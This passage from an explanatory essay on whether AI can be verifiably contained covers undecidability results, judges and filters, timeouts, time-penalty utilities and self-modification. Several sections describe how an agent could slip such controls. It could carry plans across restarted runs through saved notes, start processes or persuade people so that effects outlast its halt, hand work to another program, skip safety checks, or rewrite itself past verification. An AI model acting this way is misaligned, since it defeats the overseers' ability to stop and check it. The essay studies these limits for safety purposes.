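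The checker may also freeze. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that nobody would then know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

A timeout removes that uncertainty if Control blocks any program for which Harm has not returned an answer within an hour. Control then never releases a harmful program, provided that Harm's "harmless" answers are correct, but it also blocks some harmless ones. It could even reject every program that contains HarmHumans without analysing the rest. Little is lost if the Goldbach program never runs, even if it is harmless. The proof that no checker can always answer and always be right does not rule out this cautious approach, because only the "harmless" answers have to be correct.

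Alfonseca and colleagues think a cautious checker would block nearly everything useful, because existing methods of proof work only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence that worked on epidemics or climate change would take the state of the world as its input. But they allow for approximate checkers with an arbitrarily small error rate, and they note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war.

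They also use Rice's theorem to argue that no general test can tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of the theorem and finds that it can't settle such questions in general. One difficulty is that the theorem covers only what a program computes, while harm also depends on what the program controls, so the same code may be harmless on a laptop and dangerous in a crane.

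### Proofs about particular programs

Engineers rarely need a method that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The paper adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

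One of the response's co-authors states the objection more strongly in a forum thread, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*. If the argument from undecidability worked, he writes, it would show that nobody can establish any property of any program, which is clearly false. Another commenter points to languages such as Coq, in which every program that passes the compiler's checks is guaranteed to halt. Coq does this by restricting how a program can repeat itself. A function that adds up a list may call itself on the rest of the list, because the list gets shorter each time and eventually runs out. If the programmer can't show that something shrinks with each call, Coq rejects the function, even if it would halt.

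*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a November 2026 preprint, gives the same reply and cites verified software as evidence. For example, a team led by Gerwin Klein proved in 2009 that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. The kernel is written in C, even though people can also write C programs that nobody can analyse. But the preprint adds that some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given system of mathematics, and that a proof is worth little if the formal definition of harm is incomplete.

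In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy accepts this reply in theory but doubts that it will help in practice. He estimates at most a 9% chance that the first general AI will have been designed for safety from the start, based on attendance at AI conferences and the generous assumption that safety researchers are ten times as productive as others. He treats the other 91% as cases where someone must check an arbitrary program. The basis for this estimate is weak, because it assumes that a group's chance of building general AI first is proportional to its number of researchers. Also, an AI that its developers didn't design for proof is still one particular program, so although proving anything about it may be very hard, Rice's theorem is not the reason.

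### Systems assembled from proven parts

Melo and colleagues agree with the standard reply and try to describe a provable AI. They assume that someone has written a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They call an AI aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine this for every AI. They therefore want developers to start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only through operations that preserve alignment.

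Components that always halt already exist. A layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes. A network with 100 layers therefore also finishes, after a number of operations known in advance.

Alignment is harder to preserve. Suppose the judge lets a robot arm turn by at most 10 degrees at a time, and two components each turn it by 8. Each is acceptable by itself, but running one after the other turns the arm by 16 degrees. Developers would have to prove that each way of combining components keeps the result within the rules.

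Melo and colleagues also offer a shortcut that works for any model that halts. The judge checks each output before it is used, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless dummy output that the judge accepts. The judge therefore accepts every final output, but the system runs more slowly and may be less accurate. They compare this to Constitutional Classifiers, which also block potentially harmful outputs from language models, but learn what to block from data and come with no proof.

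The dummy output is a fallback action, so it has the same problems as the fallbacks in driverless cars. The judge must accept at least one output for every input, but a car that has already stopped on a railway crossing may have no safe option left. A proof that every output passes the judge is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and they leave it to others.

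### Closing the loop

An agent built on a language model that always halts can still run forever, because a token limit on each response doesn't limit the number of responses. Melo and colleagues point out that the judge's approval of single responses therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the agent as a whole. They add that forcing a model to continue by inserting "Wait", as in budget forcing, makes halting even harder to guarantee.

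Melo and colleagues propose making sure that the agent reaches a final state that no later input can make it leave. A counter around the whole loop could force this after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, the model could contain a hidden parameter that changes with every step until the model can produce only its closing token. If someone then inserted "Wait", the model would produce the closing token again. They compare this built-in end to biological ageing and call it the AI's "mortality".

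A counter around the loop is an ordinary timeout. A limit built into the model might be harder to remove than one in a settings file, but an agent that can edit its own parameters could still change it.

### 2^80 steps and 32 final states

Any real computer has finite memory, so all its properties are decidable in principle, but a practical limit has to be much tighter than the one set by its memory. In the 2024 preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 steps, compared with the 2^1,000,000 possible states of a computer with a million bits of memory. They also suggest about 2^5, or 32, final states, few enough for a group of specialists to study each one. The agent may keep looping among its final states, but each loop should also have at most about 32 steps. The published paper keeps both figures, which are only examples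 in both versions.

At a billion steps a second, a program would take 38 million years to run 2^80 (about 1.2 × 10^24) steps, so a limit that high would not interrupt any ordinary freeze. 2^80 is more reasonable as a limit on the number of cases to check. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second could check that many cases in two weeks if each took one operation, or in 38 years if each took a thousand.

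But just 80 bits of memory, about enough to store a phone number as text, have 2^80 possible states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^25 possible five-token prompts, which is more than 2^80, so nobody could verify it by trying every input.

Specialists could inspect all thirty-two final states, but only if those states describe the program alone. An agent may end in the state "finished" after correctly filing a tax return or after deleting it, and specialists who look only at the final state could not tell which had happened.

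### What halting makes decidable

According to Melo and colleagues, once halting is decidable, other properties such as alignment become decidable too. But a guarantee of halting is not enough for this. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that reads a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, prints "harm" if *M* has halted by then and "safe" if not, and then stops. The new program halts on every input, but it prints "harm" for some *n* if and only if *M* eventually halts. Therefore, no general test can determine whether such a program will ever print "harm".

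The number of possible inputs must also be finite. Melo and colleagues meet this condition in their main example, a neural network whose input always has *L* bits. A computer can try all 2^*L* inputs and run the judge, which must also always halt, on each output. They call the problem "decidable, though intractable". A 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image has 784 bits, so there are about 10^236 possible images. For an agent, the inputs include everything it reads during a run. If it reads 1,000 bits at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100,000 possible sequences.

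Melo and colleagues mention a faster method for networks that divide their inputs into regions and apply one simple formula within each. It checks a whole region at once rather than each input separately. The method still takes too long when there are too many regions, and it works only if the judge is simple enough to evaluate over a whole region.

A time limit can also make a safety test unreliable if the limit later changes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), another November preprint, examines a test that checks only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. The test always finishes, but it misses dangerous programs that are too slow to show their behaviour in time. For example, a program that waits for 1,001 steps before it does harm will pass a 1,000-step test. This does not matter if the program is also stopped after 1,000 steps when it is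 in use. But if a developer later raises that limit to 2,000 steps, the program can do harm even though it passed the test.

Some programs that never halt are easy to verify. Suppose a program for traffic lights cycles forever through four settings: green for north–south, all red, green for east–west, all red. No setting shows green in both directions, and each leads only to the next, so the program never lets cars from both directions enter together. The proof requires checking only the four settings and the steps between them, and it holds however long the program runs. Guaranteed halting is therefore one way to make a system easier to verify, but not the only way, and it would be the wrong choice for traffic lights.

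### Harm before the halt and after it

A program that is guaranteed to halt can still do harm before it does. The HarmHumans procedure in the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues takes a finite time, so a program that runs it and then stops satisfies any halting requirement. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting does not guarantee alignment, but describe it as a starting point that makes further checks possible.

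The proposed filter catches a harmful output only if the judge reviews it before it takes effect. An agent that sends messages or moves money acts throughout its run, so the judge has to approve each action in advance. The judge also has to consider the agent's earlier actions, because an agent limited to $1,000 per transfer can still empty a $500,000 account with 500 transfers.

Repeated calls cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent always stops within ten minutes, but an ordinary scheduling program restarts it every hour. If the agent saves notes for its next run, it can work on one plan for years even though every run halts. As with The AI Scientist's repeated attempts, a useful limit would have to cover all the runs together. The judge would also need to read the notes, because a harmless-looking note from one run may be an instruction for the next.

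An agent can also start something that outlasts it. It might launch another program, place a standing order with a supplier or persuade a person to carry on the work. An operating system can shut down the other program along with the agent, but it can't cancel the order or stop the person. A proof that the agent halts doesn't establish anything about these later effects unless it also covers what the agent sets in motion.

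### What a time penalty would reward

The counter stops the agent from outside. Melo and colleagues also propose giving the agent a reason to stop, through the utility function

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*).

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and *C*(*t*) is a cost that depends on the running time *t*. They require the cost to always increase with time and, after some time *T*, to exceed any possible reward. They illustrate this with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron but doesn't know how to stop it, so it floods the house. They argue that a time penalty would make the broom stop even if the water had risen too high for anyone to measure the level.

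The proposal's two conditions don't guarantee that the agent halts. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, and an agent that stops after *t* minutes scores its reward minus a penalty of 12*t*/(*t* + 1). The penalty always increases and exceeds 10 after five minutes, but it never reaches 12. An unexpected delay has kept the agent busy for 20 minutes without any reward, and it believes that each further minute has a 1% chance of producing a result worth 10. If it stops now, it scores about −11.4. Another minute adds only 0.026 to the penalty but 0.1 to the expected reward, so the agent does better by continuing. Each later minute adds even less to the penalty. If the result doesn't exist and the agent never revises its estimate, it will search forever.

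The penalty for taking more time has to keep rising fast enough to make the agent stop. Melo and colleagues suggest an exponential penalty, α*e*^(β*t*), which does this when rewards are limited. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the twenty-first minute adds about 12 to the penalty, more than any reward the agent could gain, so it should stop.

Even then, the agent stops only if it tries to maximise *U*. Whether an AI pursues the objective its designers specified is known as the inner alignment problem, which Melo and colleagues set out to make decidable. A penalty can't guarantee halting unless someone has already solved that problem for the agent, whereas a counter that ends the process works whatever the agent is trying to do.

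The penalty gives an agent that does maximise *U* a reason to skip slow safety checks and avoid questions from a supervisor, because both take time. The agent can also avoid the penalty by handing the work to another program and halting at once. In the tale, the broom would enchant a second broom and lie down. The penalty also does nothing about harm that occurs before it becomes large enough to matter. If the cauldron is full after two minutes but the broom stops only after twenty, it will pour water on the floor for eighteen minutes.

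Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents learn to act as if nobody will stop them, whereas this penalty makes stopping part of the agent's goal. That could make the agent unwilling to continue when a person wants it to repair a mistake. The 2024 preprint acknowledges that the penalty would also reduce what the AI can do over long periods.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their paper restates known theorems and reports no experiments. They also acknowledge that properties that become decidable may still take far too long to check, and that the same construction that makes a provably aligned AI could make a provably misaligned one. They expect developers to struggle to keep a system capable while restricting it enough to verify.

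### A checker that needs as long as the program

Trying every case is usually impossible, so a practical verifier needs shortcuts. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that any verifier will lack a shortcut for some programs, even when it only has to decide whether a program halts within *T* steps.

They define three terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They show that no system can have all three properties.

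For the time-limited case, they construct a program that asks the system, *A*, whether the program itself will halt within *T* steps. The program halts immediately if *A* answers no and loops forever if *A* gives any other answer.

Suppose *T* is 1,000,000 and the program needs 20 steps besides those that *A* uses. If *A* took 900,000 steps to answer "it will not halt in time", the program would halt after 900,020 steps, and *A* would be wrong. An accurate *A* therefore can't give that answer within 999,980 steps. It can't answer "it will halt in time" either, because the program would then loop forever. If *A* has to stop within 999,980 steps, its only accurate answer is "don't know".

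Someone who trusts *A* can solve the problem in a few lines. The program halts only if *A* answers that it won't halt in time, and *A* is never wrong, so the program doesn't halt within a million steps. *A* could correctly give the same answer after more than a million steps, because the program could no longer halt in time. The question is decidable, but answering it takes *A* about as long as running the program for *T* steps. Lloyd's argument about forecasting other programs' decisions has a similar structure.

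The same method works for harm. A program can ask a verifier whether the program is harmless, then do harm if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise. An accurate verifier that always halts and does no harm itself can never call this program harmless, although it is. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy to allow probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25. A verifier that meets this standard and always halts must still answer "don't know" for some program that halts at least 99% of the time.

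These results depend on demanding definitions. A single unsolved problem disqualifies a system as a human-level reasoner, and the problems in the proofs are programs that query the verifier about themselves. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and they speculate that such self-reference may become plausible in general-purpose systems. The human solution also depends on trusting *A*, because the short proof fails if *A* sometimes makes mistakes.

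A developer could train a new version of *A* to recognise the troublesome program, but the same construction would then produce another program that defeats the new version. A verifier built for Melo and colleagues' proposal should therefore refuse any program it can't analyse in time, including some harmless ones.

### Finite machines of every size

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to the proposal in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a computer can check any one fixed, finite system by trying every case, but in the worst case no fast method is likely to exist. He compares the problem to chess, which has a finite number of positions but too many to examine. His main objection is that checking one finite system doesn't provide a test that covers finite systems of every size.

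This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A complete run of a Turing machine fits into a table with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the tape. A logical formula can express the rules for such a table: the first row contains the input, each row follows from the one before, and the last row shows the machine halting. There is a finite table that satisfies the formula if and only if the machine halts. Proving that no such table exists therefore proves that the machine never halts. No algorithm can do this for every machine that never halts, even though each table is finite and easy to check.

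Melo and colleagues can accept this theorem without giving up their proposal. They want to verify particular architectures with fixed limits, which is possible in principle, according to the preprint. The preprint's objection matters only if a guarantee has to cover hardware of unlimited size.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks it does, because he assumes a general AI can rewrite its own code without restriction and may become a system nobody has checked. He proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change. Adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help in his model, because a supervisor able to analyse the first AI fully would be just as hard to verify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), also a preprint, describes a similar limit in logic. Even an imaginary machine that could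 solve the halting problem for ordinary programs could not solve it for machines like itself.

Unrestricted self-modification is a strong assumption. An AI confined to one computer can become only a program that fits in its memory. There are finitely many such programs, so checking them all is possible in principle, though infeasible in practice. Developers can also allow only changes that they have proved to be safe, much as Melo and colleagues want to allow only proven operations. According to the preprint, its theorem may not apply to such a system, which would have less capacity to improve itself.

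Even a feasible check takes time. If an AI rewrites itself every ten minutes and each check takes an hour, it must either wait for approval or run unverified versions most of the time. Waiting is safer when a delay does little harm, but it could be a serious problem for a system that controls a power grid. The last approved version could keep running during the check. If the check exceeds its time limit, the system would discard the new version and keep the old one.
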